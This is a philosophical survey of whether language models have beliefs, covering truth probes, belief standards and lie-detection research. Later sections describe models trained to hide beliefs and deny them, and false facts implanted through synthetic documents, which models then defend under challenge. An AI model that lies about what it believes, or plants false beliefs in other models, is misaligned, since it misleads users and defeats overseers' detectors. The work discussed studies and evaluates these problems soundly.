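It may be that no amount of training can make a language model fully rational. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that any system that works by predicting the next word will give incoherent probabilities when asked about the world. Someone could then sell it a set of bets on which it is certain to lose money overall. For instance, a gambler who thinks there is a 60% chance of rain and a 50% chance of no rain would pay 60p for a bet that returns £1 if it rains and 50p for one that returns £1 if it doesn't. She would spend £1.10 and get £1 back whatever the weather.

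People also fail to meet these high standards, so anyone who uses them to deny that models have beliefs would probably have to deny that people do. Folk psychology assumes only that strong evidence against a belief usually weakens it and that irrelevant information usually doesn't. The results on example order are more troubling than violations of the high standards, because they suggest that irrelevant features of a prompt can have large effects.

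### Helton's requirement

Grace Helton, a philosopher at Princeton, thinks that the ability to revise is part of what makes a state a belief. According to Helton (2020), in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*, anyone who believes something and has strong, undefeated evidence against it must be able to revise it. The argument has two premises:

1. Anyone who believes *p* and has strong enough evidence against *p* has a rational obligation to revise the belief.
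2. Anyone who has a rational obligation to revise a mental state is able to do so, using the psychological mechanisms and skills she already has.

The requirement concerns the ability to revise beliefs, so a stubborn person who rarely changes her mind can still have them. The revision need not be voluntary, since we also exercise other abilities without deciding to, such as falling asleep or recognising a friend's voice. Helton cites evidence that people moderate a wide range of views when someone encourages them to consider the other side. But the requirement excludes some states that seem to be beliefs. If someone has a delusion that no evidence could shift, Helton denies that she believes it, even if she sincerely asserts it, acts on it and draws conclusions from it. Fodor's condition might well count the delusion as a belief, because the delusion combines with her other mental states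 in familiar ways.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider how a sceptic could apply Helton's paper, which isn't about AI, to language models. If a model can no longer learn once its weights are frozen, it can't revise anything in response to evidence, so by Helton's argument it has no beliefs. Retraining doesn't count, because Helton requires an ability that rests on the subject's current mechanisms, and developers retrain a model using machinery that the finished model doesn't have. Cappelen and Dever discuss a similar objection, that ChatGPT can't update its beliefs, in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), which defends the view that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent.

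Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can learn from its prompt. They distinguish occurrent beliefs, which are active in someone's present thinking, from lasting or "dispositional" ones. They suggest that a model's activations hold occurrent representations and its weights hold dispositional ones. When a user corrects a model, its activations change, so it could have revisable occurrent beliefs even if its dispositional representations never change and so don't count as beliefs. The model loses the correction when the conversation ends, but people also forget things.

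This reply works well for occurrent beliefs. A woman with severe amnesia might learn that her brother has moved to Canada and forget it ten minutes later, and it would be strange to say she never believed it. But Helton's argument also covers dispositional beliefs, so the reply concedes a lot. Suppose a model's weights incline it to say that Missoula is the capital of Montana. A user tells it that the capital is Helena, and it agrees and plans a visit to the state government there. In the next conversation it says Missoula again. On Goldstein and Levinstein's account, the stored information about Missoula was never a belief, even though it influenced thousands of answers.

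They may not need to concede this much. Helton counts suspending a state as a way of revising it, along with weakening or eliminating it. While the correction is in the prompt, the stored information about Missoula no longer controls the model's answers about Montana, so one could call it suspended. But the model later returns to its old answer with no new evidence for it, which is unlike ordinary forgetting. A system that saved the correction and put it back into later prompts would do better, as Lampinen and colleagues' artificial memory did with training text, though part of the lasting belief would then lie outside the network.

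### Must a thinker be rational?

In *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang (2024) argue that ChatGPT doesn't think because it doesn't respond correctly to its evidence. They hold that thinkers are by nature rational, and that if ChatGPT did think, its poor responses to evidence would mean it was not rational.

"Rational" has a fairly modest meaning here. As Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) explain in *How LLMs Might Think*, Stoljar and Zhang count a thinker as rational if most of her inferences are correct, and an inference as correct if its premises entail or confirm its conclusion. They allow for the many mistakes that psychologists have found in human reasoning. But they think a supposed thinker that never responded correctly to evidence would be better described as not thinking.

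Their case against ChatGPT depends on the claim that its premises would always be about statistical patterns among words, such as how often "Paris" follows "the capital of France is". Inferring a conclusion about the city of Paris from such premises would confuse a word with the thing it names. If the conclusions were also about words, the inferences might be correct, but ChatGPT would be thinking only about words.

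This is the weaker half of the argument. Facts about words can be evidence for facts about the world. A historian who finds that hundreds of independent letters mention a flood in a certain year has good evidence that the flood happened. Evidence from inside models also makes it doubtful that all of a model's premises are about words. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Haiku's internal state for Texas with one for California, the model named California's capital, which is easier to explain if the internal state is about a place than if it is about a word.

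Gottlieb and colleagues instead attack the claim that thinkers must be rational. They argue that if a model were irrational, it would have to be thinking, because irrationality consists in making bad inferences, and a bad inference is still an inference. They check several theories of inference and find that each allows for bad inferences. For example, the philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks that an animal can infer by judging that its present situation resembles earlier ones. Some lions have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed is safe to attack. A lioness who attacks when the sand is slightly too shallow to hold the giraffe may get kicked, but she has still made an inference, because she judged that the situation resembled earlier ones.

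They pay particular attention to a rule-based theory by Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum. On this theory, a move from one mental state to another is an inference if three things are true. The states have a structure of parts, like sentences. A rule built into the mind leads from one to the other because of that structure, whatever the states are about. And nothing else intervenes to cause the move. One such rule is:

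If F(x), then G(x). F(x). Therefore G(x).

People use the same rule to infer wet streets from rain and an infection from a fever. The theory doesn't require the rule to be good. A mind could have a built-in rule that leads from "If it rained, the street is wet" and "The street is wet" to "It rained", which is a logical fallacy. A mind can also have a good rule but often fail to follow it because something else interferes.

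Bad inferences are still inferences, but this doesn't fully answer Stoljar and Zhang. A bad move in chess is still a move, yet someone who never made a legal move wouldn't be playing chess. Similarly, thinkers may be able to make many bad inferences but not only bad ones. The fallacious rule isn't a clear counterexample, because a wet street is some evidence of rain. By Stoljar and Zhang's own standard, the premises often confirm the conclusion, so a mind with this rule would often be right to use it.

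### A test for association

Gottlieb and colleagues take no position on whether models think, but they believe that any thoughts models have are probably arational rather than irrational. Arational thoughts follow one another by association and are not open to rational assessment. They don't claim that neural networks must work this way, since a network could in principle carry out inferences.

Their test comes from the psychology of learning. Suppose someone eats lutefisk, a Nordic dish of dried fish, and is then violently sick. The smell will make her feel ill long afterwards. Telling her that the fish itself was fine but somebody had poisoned it won't help, because the link between the smell and the nausea doesn't respond to reasons. Psychologists can weaken such links by extinction, repeatedly presenting one thing without the other. A dog that salivates at a bell will gradually stop if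 no food follows. Psychologists can also use counterconditioning, which attaches an opposite value to something, as when a shock collar teaches a dog to stay in the yard.

By contrast, someone who infers from a wet street that it rained will give up that conclusion once she learns that a street cleaner has just passed. Gottlieb and colleagues propose that a mental transition is probably an association if we can directly change it only by extinction or counterconditioning, and never by giving reasons. They then consider four ways of changing what a language model does.

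| Method | Example | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| More pre-training | A model that learned to follow "sleep" with "furiously" trains on Wikipedia and comes to prefer "peacefully" | Extinction |
| Fine-tuning on ratings | Human raters give low scores to "That's a stupid question", and the model stops writing it | Counterconditioning |
| Changing a setting, such as how randomly the software picks tokens | Answers to "Where is Paris?" become more varied | Not direct, so it tells us nothing |
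| Chatting | A user tells the model that Baltimore isn't in Texas | Not rational persuasion, if it changes the model at all |

They compare changing a setting to using an electrode to make someone think of food whenever she tries to do arithmetic. This would disrupt both associations and inferences, so we could not use it to find out which she had been using.

Their account of pre-training fits the example about sleep but is less convincing in general. The modular addition network switched from memorising to calculating while it trained repeatedly on the same sums. Extinction weakens an existing link between two things when one stops accompanying the other, but here the pairings never changed. Training on documents that state a new fact can also lead a model to use that fact in other contexts.

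The first two rows of the table can't establish the conclusion, because the test is whether extinction and counterconditioning are the *only* ways to change a transition. A teacher can train a pupil out of a fallacy by marking it wrong every time, but the pupil may still have been making inferences, since an explanation might also have worked. The conclusion therefore depends on chatting, which looks much more like giving reasons.

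### Can a prompt give a model a belief?

Gottlieb and colleagues discuss a prompt that gives *y* = 3, 5 and 7 for *x* = 1, 2 and 3 and asks for *y* when *x* = 4. A model can infer that *y* = 2*x* + 1 and answer 9. They grant that this seems to be real learning and doesn't look much like associative learning.

They nevertheless deny that it shows a model responding to reasons. They argue that a consideration is someone's own reason for changing her mind only if she believes it. If she thinks a friend is joking when he says Baltimore isn't in Texas, his remark can't be her reason for giving up the view that Baltimore is the capital of Texas. They also hold that beliefs are standing states, which a model would plausibly store in its weights. Chatting doesn't change the weights, so they conclude that nothing in a prompt can become a belief, and therefore that it can't be the model's reason for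 anything.

This step is hard to defend. At the start of their paper, Gottlieb and colleagues say that thoughts include occurrent judgements as well as standing beliefs. A person can act on a judgement she has just made. If she hears a crash and runs to the kitchen, her reason is that something has fallen, even if she forgets the incident within the hour. To defend the step, they would have to show that an occurrent judgement can't be a reason, or that a model's activations can't contain one. The fact that the weights are frozen doesn't establish either claim, because activations depend on the prompt as well as on the weights.

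A model also has a short-lived counterpart of a standing belief, because its states for earlier tokens remain available for the rest of the conversation. If a user mentions a nut allergy at the beginning, the model can use that information when suggesting a dessert much later, even if everything in between was about train times.

They also suggest that it is "a bit forced" to speak of changing a model by chatting, since its underlying dispositions stay the same. But people's underlying dispositions often stay the same too when they change their minds. Someone may be disposed to infer rain from wet streets unless she learns that a street cleaner has passed. When she learns this and withdraws her conclusion, her general disposition hasn't changed, because it already included the exception, but we still say that she responded to a reason.

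The argument from frozen weights therefore fails, but this doesn't show that models respond to reasons. Mentioning Maryland might make "Baltimore" less likely after "the capital of Texas" only because of how these words occur together. In an experiment modelled on the lutefisk case, researchers could give a model examples that suggest a pattern, then tell it that most of them came from a faulty instrument. If the model responds to reasons, it should then rely on the pattern less, but not if it is told in nearly the same words that the faulty instrument was in another laboratory. Evidence that models are sensitive to the order of examples, and to stray words in stories about belief, suggests that some would do badly on a large set of such tests.

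Gottlieb and colleagues also reply that we can't tell whether a prompt changes a model rationally unless we already know that the model makes inferences. This may be true if our only evidence comes from conversations. They deliberately based their test on behaviour, but experiments inside models provide independent evidence. For example, the markers that Prakash and colleagues found in Llama work the same way for different characters and drinks, which is at least close to a rule that applies because of structure. Gottlieb and colleagues cite contrary evidence, including Klein's argument that models don't use structured representations, so it isn't yet clear whether models count as making inferences under the rule-based theory.

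Written reasoning makes Gottlieb and colleagues' position harder to accept. Goldstein and Levinstein cite research from 2022 in which models did much better on difficult problems when prompted to write out the steps. For the model, a step it has written has the same status as something a user has typed. If nothing in the prompt could be a reason for a model, then no line it wrote in a calculation could be its reason for the next, even when it checks the line, finds an error and changes its answer. Gottlieb and colleagues could accept this and say that the lines merely trigger one another. They could also point to Haiku's mistaken account of its addition, but that shows only that a model can write steps it didn't use. Researchers can test whether a model uses its written steps by altering a figure partway through a calculation and seeing whether the final answer changes to match.

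Shai and colleagues' networks show more directly why it is a mistake to look for all of a model's beliefs in its weights. After the letter A, the network's activations give state 1 a probability of about 0.85. After A and B, they give it about 0.355. The weights are the same in both cases, so they can't contain the network's current estimate, though they determine how it changes with each new letter. If anything in the network resembles an opinion about the hidden state, it is in the activations, and it changes with the evidence. It is less clear whether this change is an inference. The effect of B depends on the letters before it, so a single association between B and state 2 can't explain it, but many associations of different strengths might produce nearly the same numbers. Buckner, who regards inference as a refined form of association, would not expect a sharp line between the two.

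## Tests for belief in a model's activations

Someone who believes that penguins can't fly will accept "Penguins are flightless", reject "Penguins can fly", and see no need for a roof on the penguin enclosure. Her belief stays the same across different wordings and guides what she does. Shai and colleagues' networks had something like a belief about one hidden state, but a language model deals with claims on every subject. If it has beliefs, its activations might contain a general pattern that separates the claims it takes to be true from those it takes to be false. Researchers have looked for such a pattern since 2022, partly because it might reveal when a model is lying.

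*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains why it makes sense to look for beliefs inside the model. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets. If someone would rather have a dollar if it rains than a dollar if it snows, she thinks rain is more likely. A language model can't receive the dollar, and it's unclear that it would care about money if it could. Its statements about its own beliefs are also unreliable. But researchers have complete access to the network, so Herrmann and Levinstein look there for an internal representation of truth. They define this as a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false, or with a degree of confidence, and whose tags help determine what the model writes.

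### Learning from labelled sentences

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using the activations of OPT-6.7b, a Meta model. They compiled 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Alan Turing invented the power loom" (false). Roughly half were true. They trained each probe on five of the subjects and tested it on the sixth, and the probes did fairly well. Success on the sixth subject would suggest that a probe had found a general mark of truth, because a probe that had learned only about its training subjects should do badly on a new one.

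Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on a larger model, LLaMA 30b, with similar results. They then tested negation, which the original statements had hardly covered. They negated many statements about science and companies, for example changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table shows the range of accuracy across three layers of the model.

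| Subject | Original statements | Negated statements, no negations in training | Negated statements, some negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

The probes in the last column did little better than chance, even though their training data included the original versions of the negated test statements and hundreds of negated statements on the other subject.

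A score of 37% is worse than guessing. A probe that ignored the word "not" would label a negated statement the same as the original, so it would get only about 18% of the scientific facts right. The actual probes scored between that and chance. Whatever they detected matched truth in simple positive sentences but stopped matching it when the sentences changed slightly.

### Learning from consistency alone

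Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a mark of truth without labelling any sentences as true or false. They relied on the fact that truth has a logical structure that few other features share, since a claim and its negation can't both be true. They took questions with two possible answers and wrote one statement for each answer. A probe then assigned each statement a probability *p*. If *x*⁺ is a claim and *x*⁻ is its negation, the two probabilities should satisfy

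*p*(*x*⁺) + *p*(*x*⁻) = 1

Their method, contrast-consistent search, penalises a probe for departing from this:

consistency penalty = (1 − *p*(*x*⁺) − *p*(*x*⁻))²

A probe could avoid the penalty by answering 0.5 every time, so Burns and colleagues added a second one for lack of confidence:

confidence penalty = min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

Training adjusts the probe to minimize the average sum of the two penalties. Here are the penalties for some possible outputs on a single pair.

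| "Penguins can fly" | "Penguins can't fly" | Consistency penalty | Confidence penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The last two rows have the same total, so the method can separate statements into two groups but can't show which group is true. It also pushes every output towards 0 or 1, so a probe score of 0.99 doesn't mean that the model is 99% sure.

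Burns and colleagues' probes were often more than 80% accurate, slightly better than the models' own answers to the same questions. This suggested that a model could represent a claim as true while answering that it is false. But the probes were just 62.1% accurate on GPT-J, the only model they tested with the same basic design as today's chatbots.

Levinstein and Herrmann had even less success when they applied the method to LLaMA 30b, using simple sentences and their negations. The penalties fell almost to zero, but accuracy was only between 50% and 57%. The lowest possible score is 50%, because researchers can always swap which side counts as true. In the last layer, the probe gave positive sentences an average of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, although about half of each group were true. It had learned to detect the word "not", which is enough to satisfy the equation. Burns and colleagues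 had anticipated this and adjusted the activations so that the two groups had the same average and spread, but the adjustment didn't work here. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that even when the adjustment works, the method assumes that the most prominent remaining difference between the two statements is the model's knowledge, and it may be something else.

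### Truth and its near neighbours

Levinstein and Herrmann accept that more varied training sentences would probably have produced better probes. Their main objection is that better probes might still not detect truth. Researchers can only label sentences whose truth is settled, which rules out "France is hexagonal" and most claims about the minimum wage. Nearly all settled truths are also widely believed, easy to check online and acceptable to say in public. A probe that detected any of these properties would score as well as one that detected truth.

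Consistency doesn't remove the problem. Let *P* be any property of a sentence *x*, such as being commonly believed. Then

Pr(*x* and *P*(*x*)) + Pr(not *x*, or not *P*(*x*)) = 1

A sentence either is both true and commonly believed or it isn't, so the probabilities of these two cases sum to one. A representation of "true and commonly believed" can therefore pass the same test as a representation of truth.

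An accurate probe may also fail to identify what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a man who forecasts share prices by asking his uncle, who is always wrong, and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs. A probe's outputs can likewise differ from the model's beliefs, because the probe is trained to be accurate and can use the model's activations in any way that helps.

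Levinstein and Herrmann did not conclude from any of this that models lack beliefs. They reject the argument that a system built to predict the next token can't track the truth, because tracking the truth may be a good way to predict tokens. Similarly, natural selection favoured reproduction rather than true belief, yet people have many true beliefs. Levinstein later argued, with Goldstein, that language models represent the world, which is consistent with this position.

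The problem of near neighbours is serious for any single test, but it arises with people too. If we heard a woman say only things that were true and widely accepted, we couldn't tell whether she was reporting her beliefs or repeating what people like to hear. We would find out by asking her about less popular truths and by watching what she does, and both methods have counterparts for language models.

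### Four standards

Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four standards that an internal representation must meet, at least to some degree, to count as belief-like.

| Standard | Requirement | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It mostly marks true claims as true on subjects where the model should know the answers | The consistency probes on LLaMA 30b, which were right 50–57% of the time |
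| Coherence | Its verdicts fit together across negation, "and", "or" and changes of wording | Azaria and Mitchell's probes, which went wrong when a sentence contained "not" |
| Uniformity | The same way of decoding it works for every subject | A representation that works for the sizes of numbers but not for the locations of cities |
| Use | The model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to determine what it writes | The nephew's forecasts, which the uncle never consults when he buys shares |

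Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, had already made progress on some of these. They built sets of simple true and false statements, including negated ones, and looked for a linear direction in the activations that separated true from false. To test for use, they asked a model whether a statement was true and shifted its activations from the "true" side to the "false" side, or the reverse, and the model's answers shifted too. Their results on uniformity were less clear, because the direction that separated true from false statements about cities changed when the statements were negated. One explanation they considered was that models mark truth separately for different kinds of statement instead of using one mark for all.

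If a model answers "false" after such a change, the change may only have disrupted its processing of the question. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a better test, though so far only as an illustration. Researchers tell the model that it is raining, that you don't want to get wet, and that you can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. They then find the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" and shift it towards falsity. If the model uses this representation as a belief, it should now recommend the newspaper. This is very close to Fodor's pattern, since the recommendation depends on both a goal and the claim about umbrellas.

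Only two of the four standards, coherence and use, are patterns in folk psychology. We expect people's beliefs to cohere, so anyone who believes that the cup is to the right of the dog should also accept that the dog is to the left of the cup. Use is the more important of the two because folk psychology explains actions by the beliefs that guide them.

Accuracy is different, because someone can be wrong about nearly everything and still have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein recognise this and considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its evidence. They chose accuracy because it is easier to test and because true beliefs would help explain why models do so well. They also connect accuracy with the philosopher Donald Davidson's principle that we can't interpret anyone unless we take most of her beliefs to be true. But that principle is about interpreting people and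 doesn't describe how one belief leads to another.

Uniformity is mainly a convenience for researchers, as Herrmann and Levinstein more or less say. In folk psychology, we assume that a neighbour can combine her beliefs about different subjects, but not that her brain stores geography and arithmetic in the same format. If she believes that the museum closes at five and that the walk takes forty minutes, she will set off before twenty past four. A model that marked truth differently for different subjects could also combine its beliefs, provided that later layers could read all the marks.

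In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested language models against all four standards. Large models did well on accuracy, and behaviour changed reliably when activations were moved along the directions the probes had found. Probes trained on varied data found directions that held across subjects. The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads, the small parallel units that carry out attention. Coherence was only moderate. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts, such as a minimal form of functionalism.

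This is the most favourable result so far and clearly improves on the failures of 2023. But moderate coherence is a weakness, since coherence is one of the two standards for belief in folk psychology. The result on use shows that the directions have effects, but the umbrella test requires more. To play the role of a belief about umbrellas, a representation has to change the decisions that depend on umbrellas and leave the others roughly as they were.

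### Where newer probes fail

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that a truth probe's success depends on the layer, the instructions in the prompt and the difficulty of the task. Probes generalised much less well when a model needed even a few steps of computation to work out whether a statement was true. The paper also describes a 2025 study in which truth directions carried over well to simple logical variations of a statement but less well to questions from general-knowledge tests, so simple negation may no longer be the main difficulty.

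A probe might find no mark for a multi-step claim because the model hasn't finished the calculation at that point, which would be harmless. People also have no immediate sense of whether 17 × 24 is 408, though they believe it once they have worked it out. We should worry more if the mark were still missing after the model had written out the steps and stated the answer.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, criticise the assumptions behind existing probes and propose one with more than two categories. This change is sensible because a probe that must label every statement true or false will label a statement about the number of stars in the Milky Way even if the model has no belief about it.

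Role-play is a harder case. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters with badly mistaken views, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 answers that people then checked. They tested whether eight existing probes would label the falsehoods as false, or as true in line with the character's beliefs. Many of the probes failed, particularly when they were tested on right and wrong answers from the same character. This comparison is the fair one because a probe that only detects whether the model is playing a conspiracy theorist will look accurate if only the conspiracy theorists say false things.

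An actor who plays a flat-earther still believes that the earth is round. Similarly, if a model had beliefs of its own, separate from those of the characters it plays, whatever marks a statement as true in its activations should stay the same when the character changes. The failures may mean that the model has no such beliefs, or only that the probes learned to detect what the current speaker accepts. Von Klinski and colleagues recommend collecting training data in which truth and character vary independently, which could help to decide between these explanations.

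To evaluate a belief detector properly, researchers need models whose beliefs they already know. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tried to create such models by training 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that they would deny. Cooney confirmed the beliefs by reading the models' written reasoning and checking that the beliefs carried over to new tasks. In earlier tests on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to a trillion weights, where a prompt simply told the model to lie, four detectors worked better on more capable models. On the specially trained models, the detectors that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with an accuracy of 0.82 when lies and honest answers were weighted equally.

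Cooney acknowledges that this comparison favours the judge, because the test included only beliefs that had already shown up in written reasoning. There is no obvious way to avoid this bias, since detectors will tend to do best when they use the same kind of evidence that researchers used to confirm the hidden belief. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

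### Implanting a false fact

Researchers can try to give a model a new belief and see what follows, rather than search for beliefs it already has. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts, ranging from plausible to absurd, in Llama 3.3 70B.

| Kind of false fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
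| Conceivable earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance, rather than the square |

Slocum and colleagues compared three methods. The first stated the fact in a prompt, using the most convincing of 20 versions written by another model. The second edited the weights directly, replacing one stored fact with another. The third, synthetic document fine-tuning, began with a detailed description of a world in which the fact was true. A language model used this description to write 40,000 documents, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers then trained Llama on these documents together with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The web pages helped stop the model from bringing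 up the fact in unrelated conversations.

To test whether a fact had spread, the researchers asked about things that depended on it, without mentioning the fact itself. For example, they taught a model that the usual temperature for baking a cake is 450°F, when it is really 350°F. Then they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in a commercial bakery, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Hotter ovens wear out sooner, so the false belief should raise the estimate. Models trained on the documents usually answered in line with the implanted fact, as did models given the prompt, except when the fact was absurd. The false law of gravity even changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Directly edited models did badly, often adopting one consequence of a fact without the rest.

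This result is much richer than GPT-3's with paraphrases about Daphne Barrington, and Slocum and colleagues found that the variety of their documents was an important reason for their success. The result also bears on whether a model's weights can hold lasting beliefs. The false baking temperature was not in the prompt when the model programmed the oven, so it must have come from the weights. If a person had read the same documents and set the oven to 450°F, we would say she did so because of what she now believed about cakes.

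The models also succeeded at practical tasks, such as one involving a smart oven's code, which is quite unlike a textbook passage. This makes it less likely that the documents taught the consequences directly, though some documents may well have discussed bakery equipment, since the description of the imagined world included implications of the fact.

### Would the model defend it?

Slocum and colleagues then tested whether the models would keep the implanted fact under pressure. They told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked them to find the errors in a text that assumed the fact, and had a second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, argue against it over four turns. Models with only the prompt often gave the fact up, while models trained on the documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade Claude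 by citing supporting details from the imagined world.

Longer reasoning made little difference. The researchers implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and varied the length of its reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens. In one case the reasoning included the common advice of 350°F but still concluded with 450°F. When the model reached an answer early in its reasoning, that answer rarely changed.

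Models applied the absurd facts less consistently. A model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. People also keep inconsistent beliefs separate, but seldom when the subject is simple and they have just used one of those beliefs. The researchers treat such cases as shallow belief, which seems right, since it is hard to say which law the model believes when it uses each for a different kind of task.

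Helton holds that a believer must be able to give up a belief in the face of strong evidence, so resisting every argument would count against a model having beliefs. Whether these models were stubborn depends on the evidence they had. Someone who had read thousands of seemingly independent articles about baking at 450°F could reasonably trust them over one persistent critic. A better test would vary the quality of the evidence and check whether the model changes its answer more readily for a good argument than for a bad one.

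### What the truth probes made of it

Slocum and colleagues also trained ordinary truth probes on general-knowledge questions and applied them to the implanted facts. Except in the most absurd cases, the probes generally classified the implanted fact as true and the real one as false, both in models trained on the documents and in models given only the prompt. Yet the prompted models tended to abandon the implanted fact when challenged. An ordinary truth probe may therefore detect what a model is treating as true in the current context, whether or not the model would keep asserting it when challenged. This is consistent with the problem posed by characters who hold false views.

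A stricter test gave different results. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects about which they had implanted nothing. They then trained probes to tell the false facts from the true ones, training each probe on 59 subjects and testing it on the sixtieth. The probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's training data and three of the five about earlier events. The most plausible implanted facts therefore looked like real knowledge.

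The probes' results do not show that the model secretly disbelieved the facts they flagged. Slocum and colleagues found that one probe relied on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a text seemed. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected traces of this. A person can also remember that a belief came from an unusual source and still hold it firmly.

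### From a mark of truth to a belief

Some philosophers use the name "representationalist folk mentalism" for representationalism combined with the claim that language models have beliefs and desires, or at least robust precursors of them. Goldstein and Levinstein's first verdict is close to the weaker claim, about precursors. Critics reply that neither probes nor interventions have found representations of the required kind in the strongest models. They consider it premature to accept the view but don't claim to have refuted it. They use the missing evidence as a guide to what researchers should look for next.

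*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) distinguishes the concepts active in a system from the propositions it represents and from its attitudes to them. A system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". A system that represents the proposition that a war has started might believe it, want it to be true, or merely suppose it in order to work out what would follow.

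Most of the evidence is incomplete by this standard. The features that Lindsey and colleagues found for Texas and for capitals represent only concepts. The markers that Prakash and colleagues traced join a character, an object and a drink into something like a proposition, but it is about what a character in a story believes. A truth direction is the best candidate for an attitude, although it may mark what is true in a story or a role as readily as what the model itself accepts. Slocum and colleagues changed a model's behavior in just the way a new belief would, but they didn't find and edit the particular state that carried the claim about cakes. No study has yet traced one claim from a state with that content, through a mark of acceptance, to a decision that depends on it.

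The critics are right that the case is incomplete, but the evidence gives it some support because the parts exist and some of them work together. The implanted facts are also hard to explain without some internal state that carries the documents' content and affects many different tasks.

Chalmers proposes a research programme that could fill the gap. He calls its central challenge "thought logging", which means building a system that records an AI system's most relevant attitudes as they change. If a model were planning a journey, the log might record that it believed the last train left at ten, briefly supposed that the train was late, and had the goal of getting the traveller home. The logging system would read occurrent attitudes from activations and lasting ones from weights, the same division that Goldstein and Levinstein use.

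The programme has a philosophical precursor in what Davidson called radical interpretation. In 1974 David Lewis posed a version of the problem, asking how we could work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means if we knew every physical fact about him but nothing yet about his mind. Davidson allowed the interpreter only facts about behaviour. Lewis's version was a thought experiment for human beings, since nobody has all the physical facts about a person, but researchers with an open-weight language model have something close to all the physical facts about the model.

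Success would not by itself vindicate folk psychology, because Chalmers uses a broad notion of "generalised propositional attitudes", which need not belong to a mind. A thermostat could have them, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of 70. He also expects that researchers may have to replace belief and desire with more precise categories. A complete log of such states might therefore satisfy Chalmers without showing whether they combine in the ways that Fodor's condition requires. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that the search for internal representations is too fragile to support claims about beliefs and desires without behavioural evidence.

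Chalmers observes that researchers have paid little attention to attitudes other than belief and knowledge. This makes the standard of use hard to apply, because they can't say what a model ought to do with a belief without some idea of what it is trying to achieve. A model aiming to inform people and one aiming to deceive them would both do better with true beliefs, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, but they would write very different things.

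## Acting on beliefs and desires

The neighbour who crosses the road for coffee does what would satisfy her desire if her belief about the café were true. This pattern is more central than the others because a system could have the other patterns without having beliefs and desires in the ordinary sense. For example, a forecasting program can track a storm and revise its estimates without wanting anything. Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use also presupposes this pattern.

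Conversation follows this pattern too. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, points out that we ask questions because we want to know something and believe the hearer may know it. Researchers disagree about whether chatbots speak for such reasons. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions.

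### What theories of belief require of action

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker defined belief and desire in terms of each other. On his account, someone desires something if she tends to act in ways that would bring it about if her beliefs were true. She believes something if she tends to act in ways that would satisfy her desires if that belief and her others were true. Because each definition relies on the other, a single action can fit different combinations of belief and desire. A woman who leaves her umbrella at home might expect it to stay dry or might want to get wet, and only what she does in other situations, such as after hearing a forecast of rain, can show which.

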